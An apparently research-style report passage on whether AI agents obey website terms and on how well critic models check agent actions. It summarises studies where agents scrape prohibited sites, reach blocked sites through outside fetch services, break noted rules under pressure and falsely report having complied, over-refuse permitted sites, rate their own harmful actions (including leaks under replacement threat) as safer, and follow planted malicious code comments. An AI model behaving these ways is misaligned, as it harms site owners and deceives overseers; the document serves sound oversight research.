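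Some legal scholars want developers to build obedience to law into the agent itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. They go further than either answer above by proposing to impose legal duties directly on AI agents. They think this is practical because current models can read laws in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate each law into code first.

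Website terms are far from the law that chiefly concerns O'Keefe and colleagues, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposes that AI systems comply with legal rules that come from legitimate institutions. But a shop's lawyers can write its terms quickly, without the legislative debate that a criminal statute goes through, and Goldman expects website owners to claim more than they should. An agent that obeyed every term as if it were a statute would give those owners a power that courts often deny them. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that AI systems borrow methods of legal interpretation, which may be more useful here because words like "personal use" need interpreting before anyone can obey them.

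The most workable way to divide responsibility is by who has the information. The developer should make the agent look up the terms, identify itself honestly and stop when a site refuses it. The user should state the purpose, disclose any licence and decide the unclear cases. If the developer leaves out the lookup, the user can't make an informed decision, which weakens the argument that the user alone should be responsible.

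### What would settle the matter

Courts could settle some of this, most usefully with a final judgment on whether a user who never saw a site's terms is bound by them because the user's agent visited the site or read the terms. Amazon's case could produce that judgment only if Amazon brought a contract claim. Reddit's case may show whether a company's bots can bind the company to a user agreement, but it concerns a developer collecting training data, not an agent acting for a customer.

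An experiment could test whether the narrower check works. Researchers could give several lawyers a few hundred proposed scripts, with the current terms, the user's purpose and any licence, and ask whether each script complies. The share of cases on which the lawyers agree would show how often a yes-or-no answer exists. Critics could then judge the same cases, first with only the command, then with the script, and finally with the terms and the facts about the user. If their errors fell sharply at the last step, the main problem would be how little information developers give them. If the errors remained on cases where the lawyers agreed, better access to the terms would not be enough.

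## Whether reading the rule leads to obeying it

Looking up a website's terms protects the website only if the agent then obeys them. Imperial and colleagues built ScrapeBench to measure how often agents do. When given links to the terms, all six agents still scraped most of the sites that prohibit scraping.

### How ScrapeBench works

The test used the 1,626 websites that explicitly prohibit scraping and another 269 that do not. For each site, the researchers told an agent to scrape the landing page. The agent's only tool fetched a web address, and the agent could use it up to five times. The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 Max.

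The researchers worded the request in eight ways. The first, neutral version contained only the task. In the second, they added that most websites have legal terms about scraping, and in the third, they told the agent to comply with the site's terms and robots.txt. The fourth version included links to those two documents, and the fifth included their text. The sixth and seventh also included the text, one with an instruction to comply and the other with a warning that scraping could breach a contract or break the law. In the eighth, they told the agent to ignore the terms and robots.txt.

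The score depends only on what the agent fetched, not on what it wrote about the rules.

| | Agent fetched the site's content | Agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Site prohibits scraping | Violation | Compliance |
| Site does not prohibit it | Permitted scrape | Over-refusal |

A violation corresponds to a miss, and an over-refusal corresponds to a false alarm. ScrapeBench has no separate critic, so the actor makes both errors itself.

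### How often the agents complied

Five of the six agents almost never complied under the neutral prompt, while the sixth, Grok, complied on 11% of the prohibited sites. The general remark about legal terms made little difference, and no agent's compliance exceeded 5.7%. An explicit instruction to comply raised compliance to 40.1% for Claude and 26.8% for Gemini. The table shows compliance on the prohibited sites under four of the other prompts.

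| Agent | Links to the rules | Text of the rules | Text and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5% | 83.6% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 75.2% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 73.9% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.9% | – | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.7% | – | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 7.6% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

Suppose that thirty-four of the forty shops prohibit scraping. At these rates, GPT-5.2 would scrape about twenty-nine of them if it had links to the rules, and about nine if it had the text. Claude would scrape about six with the text. Pasting in the rules helps three of the agents a great deal, but users won't paste eighty documents into a prompt. A developer could have the harness fetch and insert them. Imperial and colleagues similarly propose that model providers put such material in their system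 prompts.

### Opening the terms and scraping anyway

When given the links, GPT-5.2 opened the terms in 82.8% of cases and robots.txt in every case, but it complied in only 14.2%. So on at least 68.6% of the prohibited sites, it opened a terms page and still scraped the site. All six agents opened robots.txt at least 60% of the time and the terms at least 52% of the time.

Many of the agents may never have seen the prohibition, so the results don't show that they read it and ignored it. The fetching tool returned only the first 8,000 characters of a page, while the researchers pasted in up to 100,000 characters of the terms. A web page's code often begins with menus and scripts, and a clause about scraping can come late in a long document. Some links were also wrong. The link for microsoft.com led to a page about recycling rules, but the scoring would count a visit to it as checking the terms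 because its address contains "/legal".

Claude noticed that the Microsoft link was wrong, wrote that it could not verify the actual terms, and scraped the site because robots.txt allowed it. Claude also could not read the terms on budget.com, because the page needed a browser to display them. It declined to scrape that site, saying it preferred to be cautious, although budget.com does not prohibit scraping. Claude lacked the same information both times but made opposite decisions, and both counted as errors. An agent that could return "unclear" and ask the user would have had a better option in both cases.

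Imperial and colleagues also examined the reasons agents gave for violations. They sampled 1,260 violations, 30 for each agent under each prompt except the one that told it to ignore the rules. The agents gave a reason in 535 of them. In 69.7% of those, the agent relied on robots.txt, which did not forbid scraping, and disregarded the terms that did. This is an easy mistake to make, since most of the prohibited sites do not forbid scraping in robots.txt. In another 18.5%, the agent misread the terms as allowing scraping. Agents treated the terms as not legally binding in only 0.9%.

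These reasons suggest that agents misunderstand the rules more often than they reject them, and Imperial and colleagues interpret them that way. But the agents gave no reason for more than half of the violations, and the reasons they did give may not be the real causes. The label "misread" is also uncertain, because the researchers counted terms as prohibiting scraping if they banned copying or reproducing content, even if they never mentioned bots. An agent that thought such a clause allowed it to fetch one page might have disagreed with this broad definition rather than misread the clause.

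### Refusing permitted sites

Claude's 99.7% compliance when told to ignore the rules is less impressive than it looks, because it also declined 98.5% of the permitted sites under the same prompt. Imperial and colleagues read its replies and found blanket refusals, with no reasoning about whether each site prohibited scraping. The words "ignore the terms" seem to have triggered the refusals.

For comparison with the agents, the researchers gave a similar task to 180 people in the United States. For each of 15 websites, participants pressed either "Scrape this site" or "Do not scrape". The first button only displayed a saved copy of the page, so nothing was really at stake. Each of six groups of 30 saw either prohibited or permitted sites, with the neutral request, links to the rules, or links and a legal warning.

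The share of prohibited sites an agent declines to scrape, minus the share of permitted sites it declines, measures how well it tells the two apart. An agent that declines every site scores zero, as does one that scrapes every site.

| | Prohibited sites declined | Permitted sites declined | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, told to comply | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 |
| Claude, text of the rules | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
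| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |
| Gemini, told to comply | 26.8% | 12.6% | 14.2 |
| Gemini, text of the rules | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
| Gemini, told to ignore the rules | 41.6% | 27.7% | 13.9 |
| People, neutral request | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| People, links and legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |

By this measure, Claude and Gemini did far better when shown the text than people did under any condition. People complied much more than the agents under the neutral request, but mainly because people were cautious about every site. The two buttons may have encouraged this caution by presenting refusal as a normal choice, which the agents' instructions did not do.

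People opened the terms less often than the agents did. When they had links, people opened the terms in 38.9% of decisions about prohibited sites. Those who opened them complied 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those who did not. Reading the terms may have caused part of this difference, but careful people are probably also more likely to open them.

### Looking up, applying and stopping

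To obey a website's terms, an agent has to find the right document, work out that it forbids the planned action, and then refrain from that action. ScrapeBench records whether an agent opened a legal page and whether it scraped the site, but not what it concluded from the page. Research on other kinds of rules shows each step more clearly.

Agents often don't look up the rules when the task does not mention them. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested coding agents on 106 tasks from open-source software projects. Each project had a written rule about contributions made with AI. Some rules banned such contributions, while others required the contributor to disclose the use of AI, run certain tests or leave a step to a human. Without extra prompting, the agents opened the relevant file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), excluding cases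 where the harness loaded it automatically. They committed 97.6% of their violations without having opened it.

In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) found the same problem with image licences. They had agents choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations from a folder of public-domain and copyrighted images. Each image's licence appeared only in the file's metadata, which the agents could open with a tool. In a sample of 100 violations, the agents had never opened the metadata in about 45%. In about 25%, they had checked it and then overridden or forgotten the licence, for example because they assumed that the user had already bought the rights to anything in the folder.

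An agent given the text of a rule may still not apply it correctly. Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *EU-Agent-Bench*, gave seven models ordinary office requests that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully under EU law, in areas such as data and consumer protection. The share of lawful actions ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Putting the relevant articles of law into Gemini's instructions and telling it to comply made a negligible difference.

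That result seems to contradict ScrapeBench, where pasting in the rules helped Gemini greatly. The kind of rule may explain the difference. A clause that bans all automated access is easy to match to a request to scrape a page, while an article of data protection law requires the agent to work out which setting in a form would make an action unlawful. The model may also matter, because Lichkovski and colleagues tried the added text only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older and smaller than the Gemini 3.1 Pro used in ScrapeBench. Their estimates are also imprecise. Gemini's 55.3% has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 65%, and in the worst category the agents used the necessary tool in only about 30% of trials.

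Sometimes nobody could apply the rule using only the information the agent has. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe actions that look proper but break company policy because of a fact the agent cannot see, such as a customer's attribute or an earlier event. A shop's objection in a letter to the user's employer would be one such fact. Reading more carefully cannot solve this problem, and neither can adding a critic that sees only what the actor sees.

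### Agents that know the rule and go on

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of failure at the last step. It tested 12 open models in simulated organisations with internal documents, chat and office tools. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could complete the user's task only by breaking a rule. To comply, the agent had to do part of the work, stop and report. The same rule appeared either in an internal document or in the user's request. Every task ran both with and without pressure to continue. Under pressure, the agent was told not to leave the task unfinished, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

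| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the cases where an agent under pressure broke a document rule, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. Another model read 98 of these runs and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting.

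In one run, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. The agent, Gemma 4 12B, found an emergency option for sending the money, noted that it was meant for payments a bank had returned, and used it anyway. When the user's request contained the same rule, the same model refused to pay, even after six prompts to continue.

The rule's position may also explain part of the jump in ScrapeBench. Pasting the terms into the prompt gave the agents more of the text and the correct document, but it also moved the rule from a web page into the user's message. ScrapeBench cannot separate these effects. If position matters as much as Lee and colleagues found, a harness that finds a ban on a shop's website should restate it alongside the user's instructions.

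Pressure can also change how an agent treats a rule. Jiang and Tang (2026) found in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that agents rarely defied a rule at once, but after repeated obstacles they began to describe a firm limit as a negotiable guideline. When they faced the same dead end without urgency, they refused and explained why. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) found in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* that models under pressure to meet performance targets took actions they later judged unethical.

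Not every agent behaves this way. In Lee and colleagues' tests, agents under pressure violated document rules at rates ranging from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested three open agents on airline customer service and showed them the policy's decision about a booking whenever they opened that booking. They acted against the decision once in 95 cases. Their violations came mainly from failing to check, and two-thirds of the forbidden cancellations by gpt-oss involved bookings it had never opened. These agents did not have to interpret a rule, because they were given its verdict on the particular booking. They could also end the task normally by refusing the customer, whereas an agent ordered to finish its task has no comparable option.

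Agents seem much more likely to obey a rule when they can still reach their goal without breaking it. In Copyright-Bench, a public-domain image was always available, and a reminder to respect copyright cut violations from about 38% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from about 36% to nearly zero for people. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested could obey a project's ban on AI contributions only by giving up the task. None refused unaided. When the harness automatically loaded a file quoting the ban, GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs and the other three agents never did.

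The price script falls between these cases. The agent can leave out the prohibited shops and still deliver a partial spreadsheet, but if only six of the forty shops remain, the user will not get what they asked for.

Coding agents do not reliably follow the rules in a project's own instruction file. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compares such files with 6,541 changes that agents made to 268 public projects. On average, the agents complied with an instruction 59.8% of the time, but there was a sharp split between instructions they always followed and ones they never followed. A developer should therefore test each important rule separately, because agents may ignore a particular rule even when their average compliance is high.

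### Whether a critic closes the gap

A separate critic with instructions to look up the terms could help with all three steps, but ScrapeBench does not test one.

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) comes closest, directly comparing self-critique with a separate critic. Its agent handled 50 simulated airline tasks under a written policy. Before each change to the records, a new call to the same model read the conversation, the policy and a checklist. It then either allowed the change, or blocked it and told the agent what was missing. In the self-critique version, the agent reviewed its own change using the same policy and checklist. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four attempts at a task. The last column covers the 24 tasks in which the right outcome was to refuse the customer.

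| Arrangement | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks that required refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 46% | 75% |
| Self-critique | 50% | 83% |
| Separate critic | 58% | 100% |

The separate critic did better than self-critique, especially where the agent had to refuse, but only by four tasks out of 50. Kang and colleagues compared the two with only one model. The critic also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 6 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 12, compared with no check. With GPT-5.4, it added only one successful task out of 114 in retail support and one out of 114 in telecom support.

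The experiment also changed two things at once. The separate critic judged the action in a new call and could block it, while in self-critique the actor made the final decision. The gain may have come from better judgement, from enforcement or from both. The policy was in the prompt throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could find the rule.

After an agent broke a project's rule, Yang and colleagues sent it a message naming the exact clause and asking it to correct its work. A perfect critic that could only give advice would do roughly the same. The message worked well when the correction meant doing more, with all four agents running the required tests in at least 90% of cases. When the correction meant withdrawing a banned contribution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. The agents had already finished the work, and a warning before they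 started might have been more effective. Still, the result is a strong reason to make a critic's verdict binding when the agent should stop.

Users also cannot count on the agent to tell them afterwards that it broke a rule. Lee and colleagues examined 178 violations, and in 60 of them the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had complied.

A binding critic would also have to recognise indirect routes. In ScrapeBench, GPT-5.2 fetched content from 409 sites through outside services that retrieve pages for others, in some cases after the site had blocked the model. A critic that looked only for requests to the prohibited domain could miss these fetches. A list of approved domains would stop them unless it included the retrieval service.

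### An experiment that would settle it

ScrapeBench is a good starting point for a decisive test, but it is simpler than real use. Each trial is one request to fetch one landing page, and the researchers tested each site once per agent and prompt. They excluded the sites that are hardest to judge, those with conditional terms, such as allowing scraping only for non-commercial purposes. They gave each model a single tool instead of running it in a full coding agent, and the makers of all six models have since released newer ones.

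A better experiment would have current coding agents write scripts like `collect_prices.py` for groups of sites, including some with conditional terms. Three judges would review each script: the agent that wrote it, a new call to the same model, and a different model. The researchers would check that every judge received the full text of the right documents. For each judge, the harness would enforce half of the verdicts and return the other half to the agent as advice. A control group would have no check. The researchers would record whether each verdict was correct, whether the agent then fetched prohibited content by any route, and how many permitted sites it left out.

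If the actor's verdicts were as accurate as the others and only enforcement reduced violations, a developer could connect the self-check to the harness and save the cost of a second model. If a new call to the same model judged more accurately than the actor, that would be a direct reason to separate judging from acting. If enforcement stopped most violations but the agents also left out many permitted shops, the critic would have replaced one error with another, as Claude did when told to ignore the terms. Further runs in which the judges had to find the documents themselves would show how much of the benefit remains when the look-up can also fail.

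## Whether a critic goes easier on its own work

Khullar and colleagues compared two of these judges, the actor and a new call to the same model. They gave both the same action and found that models tended to judge it more leniently when it appeared as their own. They call this self-attribution bias. An agent with this bias may approve a command that the same model would block in a new conversation.

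### The same patch in three positions

Khullar and colleagues had models write patches (code changes) for bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, and then rate whether the patches were correct. They chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, to get plenty of faulty patches, and ran each project's own tests to find out which patches worked. The table shows how well GPT-5's ratings separated its working patches from its faulty ones.

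| Where GPT-5 rated the patch | What the conversation looked like | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | The user's message contains the patch and asks for a rating | 0.99 |
| Same turn | GPT-5 writes the patch and rates it in one reply | 0.89 |
| Next turn | GPT-5's last reply contains the patch, and the user then asks for a rating | 0.92 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5 ranked about 1 in 100 of these pairs wrongly when it rated patches in a new conversation, about 8 in 100 when it rated them in the next turn, and about 11 in 100 when it rated them in the same turn.

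GPT-5 raised its ratings of faulty patches more than its ratings of working ones, and no change to the pass mark can fully undo that. If it had added a point to every rating instead, its AUROC would not have changed, and a developer could have corrected for the bias by raising the pass mark by a point.

### Dangerous actions

In another test, on security, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in source files that looked like notes from the project's maintainers and called for unsafe code, such as insecure shell commands. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed the planted comment, then asked the model whether to approve its patch. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared as the model's own work as when it appeared in a new conversation. Every patch was dangerous, so every approval was a miss, and the test did not measure how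 the bias affects false alarms.

The largest shifts came from a simulated office in which an AI assistant handled company email, was threatened with replacement, and could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own. Reversals this large were uncommon, though reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, gives a more typical figure. Models forced to click a phishing link then rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

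Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model went easier on its own work in some settings but not in all of them. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before it rated the risk of code did not consistently reduce this bias, so developers can't count on longer reasoning to make a self-check fair.

The tasks were short, so the size of the bias in a coding session with hundreds of actions is unknown. In some of the computer-use tests, models denied taking the harmful action, and Khullar and colleagues excluded those cases. Excluding them may make the models look more lenient than they are, since a model that denies an action has presumably recognised it as bad. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

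### "You wrote this" has little effect

Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model goes easy on an action because it knows the action is its own. They showed models the same insecure patches in a new conversation, with a prompt that said the model had written the patch, said a different model had, or did not mention the author. A model's average ratings under the three prompts usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ratings of risk dropped much further when the patch was in the model's own previous reply, even when the prompt did not say who wrote it.

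A developer therefore gains little by hiding the author's name from a critic in a new conversation. Telling the actor to "review this as if a stranger wrote it" probably would not fix a self-check either, because the patch would still be in the actor's own reply. However, Khullar and colleagues did not test that instruction in a self-check.

Tsui's work on the self-correction blind spot suggests a possible reason that models go easier on their own errors. Tsui measured the average difference in the internal activity of two small open models between seeing an error in their own reply and seeing the same error in a user's message. Subtracting this difference while a model processed an error in its own reply made it correct more such errors. A random change of the same size mostly had no such effect. The models apparently represent whose turn a piece of text belongs to, and this affects whether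 they correct errors in it.

Tsui's results are more encouraging about reasoning. Models trained to reason had a small blind spot, and sometimes a slightly negative one, meaning they corrected their own replies more often than the user's. This is consistent with the persistent bias in Claude Sonnet 4 because the tasks differ. Tsui measured whether a model recovers from a mistake while still working on a problem, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge finished work. A model may have learned to backtrack mid-calculation without learning to grade its completed patches fairly.

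### Tests on other models' actions hide the problem

A fixed set of recorded actions is convenient for testing a critic because the developer can label the actions once and reuse them. To test self-critique this way, the developer inserts a recorded action into the conversation as though the model under test had just produced it. Khullar and colleagues found that such a test can miss the bias completely. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches this way, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the same turn and the next turn. From those scores, a developer would conclude that self-critique worked as well as a new conversation. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its scores were 0.89 and 0.92.

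When Khullar and colleagues had each model judge every model's code, the bias was strongest when a model judged its own. When essays the models had not written were presented as their own, three of the ten models were more lenient on average and seven were harsher. There were exceptions, such as the phishing scenarios, where models rated supplied actions as less risky when the actions appeared to be their own.

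So the position of an action matters most when the model really produced it. One possible reason is that models can sometimes tell that inserted text is not theirs, and may then judge it as someone else's. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a model that noticed missing spaces in a reply attributed to it and called them "inconsistent with how I typically write". But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Tsui's planted errors were not the models' own either, and they still produced a large blind spot.

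Recorded actions are a fairer test of a separate critic than of an agent that critiques itself. A separate critic also receives the action in a new conversation in real use, so the test resembles the real task. A developer who relies on self-critique has to let the agent produce its own actions and then measure its verdicts on them.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a related bias, found earlier, in which a model rates its own outputs above equally good outputs by others. It depends on differences between texts, whereas self-attribution bias changes how a model rates the same text depending on where it appears in the conversation. A critic can therefore show self-preference even in a new conversation that doesn't identify who wrote each text.

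In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. The models disproportionately chose their own summaries over those by people and other models. GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time. Training on 500 articles raised this accuracy above 90% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Labels mattered more here than in the patch test. When the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary falsely labelled as theirs on one of the two news collections. On the other, the swap made no clear difference.

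Later work found that many measurements of self-preference were too high. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, so it may choose its own wrong answer simply because it is uncertain. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. In a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

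Some self-preference remains after such controls, and it can be strong in code. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing program when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and below 1 for one large Qwen model. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely made mistakes about other models' programs. Its own failures may also be harder to spot, since it writes better code. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and to zero in the easiest one.

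### A test that found no bias

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, June 2026) found no sign that models protect their own drafts during revision. The study used IFEval, a set of writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as "respond in all capital letters". A model wrote a draft that broke a rule. The researchers then generated small edits and used the checking program to select one that fixed the violation without breaking any other rule. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from a different family also accepted or rejected the edit, but in a new conversation.

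Over 85 drafts, the authors rejected 15.3% of these good edits and the fresh models rejected 20.4%. The gap is

15.3 − 20.4 = −5.1 percentage points

with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7. A model that defended its own writing would reject more edits than a fresh model and produce a positive gap. When authors did reject an edit, they almost always pointed to a flaw. In 38 of 39 rejections the reason was of this kind, for example that the edit included a required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. Only one author gave the reason that it preferred the original.

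The interval's upper end of 2.7 points is weaker evidence against defensiveness than it seems, because the fresh model always came from another family. The gap therefore also reflects how strict that family was, and a strict fresh model could hide a defensive author. Author models from all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of edits, while fresh models rejected 8.8% of the edits to GPT-4o-mini's drafts and 43.6% of the edits to Llama's. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude an effect smaller than about 13 points, and describe the bias as weak or absent in this setting, not as disproved.

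### How both results can be true

The models that rated patches had to notice a fault without help, while the author models in Guey and Bougault's experiment received an edit that already pointed to the fault. A model could easily overlook a mistake in its own work but still accept a correction when shown one.

The kind of rule also matters. A critic can see at a glance whether a draft is in capital letters, but deciding whether a patch works or a command is dangerous takes judgement, which leaves more room for bias. Pombal and colleagues tested the same twelve judges on both kinds of task. On IFEval, the dataset Guey and Bougault used, only two judges showed statistically significant self-preference, and GPT-5's ratio was 1.5 instead of 20. Guey and Bougault also chose mid-range models, because the best models make too few mistakes on IFEval to study, so their result may not carry over to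 the models in current coding agents.

The patch and email experiments are the closer match for checks before execution, because an actor reviewing a shell command has to find the problem itself, without a correct alternative prepared for it. The null result is more relevant once a separate critic has objected. It suggests that an actor will usually accept a specific correction to its own work, at least when the correction is small and does not mean giving up the task.

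### Judging in a new conversation

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the transcript and the proposed action into a new conversation and asking for the verdict there. The same model can still be the critic, but it receives the action as material from a user instead of as something it has just done. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* similarly suggests having an independent subagent check code before the agent commits it, to catch problems that familiarity might obscure. Teaching slides from UT Austin caution that a new context is "not automatically smarter" and is useful because it is independent.

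Using a new conversation for the critic mainly adds computation. A provider can store the intermediate results of reading a conversation, called a KV cache, so a follow-up question to the actor needs little new computation. A new conversation begins with different text, so the critic has to read its material from the start. If each of 200 reviews in a session meant reading 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the critic would read 10 million tokens. Giving it a 5,000-token extract each time would reduce this to 1 million, but someone would have to decide what the critic needs.

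Direct evidence that the remedy works is weaker than the evidence for the bias. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model look for them. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of errors the critic found with the share of its reports that were correct.

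| Review | Errors found | Reports that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The new session did clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its small lead over a single review could be due to chance. It found slightly fewer errors and raised fewer false reports. Song first reported a clear lead over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after finding that it depended on one of three runs. Song also had to discard a run whose records might not have been genuine model output. The comparison is also rough because the reviews were in English in the new sessions and in Korean in the old ones.

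The critic in Song's new sessions also saw only the text, not the user's request, which a critic of commands would need. In the airline experiment by Kang and colleagues, the separate critic saw the conversation and the policy. It beat self-critique, though it could also block actions.

A critic can still be lenient in a new conversation. If the transcript includes the actor's explanations, they can persuade the critic, which is why Claude Code's auto mode strips them out. Pombal and colleagues also found self-preference in separate calls with unlabeled code. Even an impartial critic may repeat the actor's mistakes if the two share the same training. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that a different model caught partly different errors.

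### The price script in a new conversation

Suppose the actor has written `collect_prices.py` and the developer wants it checked before it runs. The easiest design is to ask the actor in the same conversation, "Does this script break any shop's terms?" The script is then in the actor's previous reply, and the actor may have written a few lines earlier that the shops seem to allow price collection. Models went easier on themselves when the check was set up this way.

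To apply the remedy, the harness would open a new conversation and put the user's request, the script, the list of addresses and the text of the shops' terms in the user's message. It would leave out the actor's remarks about the shops. Adding the words "another model wrote this script" would do no harm but probably wouldn't help.

The developer can further reduce the room for bias by asking the critic a narrower question. "Do these terms forbid automated collection, and in which clause?" is closer to the checkable rules on which self-preference was weak than "Is this script acceptable?", which calls for an overall judgement, like the ratings of patches. The harness could ask the narrower question once for each of the forty shops, which would also keep each message short. It could then send the actor a specific correction, such as a list of thirty-four addresses to remove. The result from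 Guey and Bougault suggests that the actor would probably accept the correction, but the harness should still block the original script in case it does not.

Before relying on this, the developer should test the check on price scripts the agent wrote itself. Scripts from another model could make the easy design look as good as the new conversation, and the developer would see no reason to pay for the extra call.

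## Whether critic and actor make the same mistakes

A new conversation can reduce self-attribution bias, but an impartial critic can still share the actor's blind spots and miss errors because it would have made them itself. If the actor overlooks that deleting a storage volume also deletes its backups, a new call to the same model probably will as well. If the actor interprets a ban on copying a shop's content as still allowing price collection, the critic may interpret it that way too.

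A critic running on the same model as the actor might have made some of the same misreadings of website terms in ScrapeBench.

### How shared blind spots limit a check

Suppose the actor breaks a rule in a share v of its actions. A share s of those breaches come from blind spots that the critic shares, and the critic approves all of them. It also misses a share m of the other breaches for reasons of its own, such as overlooking a line in a long script. The share of all actions that are undetected breaches is then

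v × s + v × (1 − s) × m = v × [s + (1 − s) × m]

In an invented example, 5% of actions break a rule (v), 30% of those breaches come from blind spots the actor and critic share (s), and the critic misses 10% of the rest (m). Out of 10,000 actions, 500 would break a rule. The critic would approve all 150 breaches that come from shared blind spots and 35 of the other 350, so 185 would get through, or 1.85% of actions. Without shared blind spots, the same critic would let through 50, or 0.5%.

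Adding copies of the critic barely helps. Suppose that any one of k copies can block an action, and that outside the shared blind spots each copy's misses are independent of the others'. The undetected share is then

v × [s + (1 − s) × mᵏ]

As k grows, mᵏ shrinks toward zero while s stays the same, so the result cannot fall below v × s, which is 1.5% here. The table uses the same invented numbers.

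| Copies of the critic | Breaches that get through | Forecast if all misses were independent | With no shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85% | 1.85% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.54% | 0.68% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 1.50% | 0.25% | 0.005% |

The third column shows a mistake a developer could easily make. In a test, one critic would miss 37% of breaches, made up of the 30% from shared blind spots and a tenth of the other 70%. A developer who assumed that each copy misses 37% independently would expect three copies to let through breaches in 0.25% of actions. The true figure is six times that. Each extra copy may also block permitted actions.

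The formula assumes that the critic always misses a shared error. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) instead gives each error its own probability α of passing a single check. The share of errors that pass k checks is then the average of αᵏ. The early checks remove the errors that are easy to spot, so the errors that reach later checks are mostly ones the critic tends to miss.

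In one of Han's examples, half of the original answers are wrong, a single check catches 70% of errors on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same error is 0.3. Of the answers that pass five checks, 4.7% are wrong, compared with 0.24% if the checks were independent. Han also shows that extra checks can eventually make the accepted answers worse if they reject correct answers faster than they remove the remaining errors. These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they show how a floor on the error rate arises but not how high it is for real agents.

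### How often models err together

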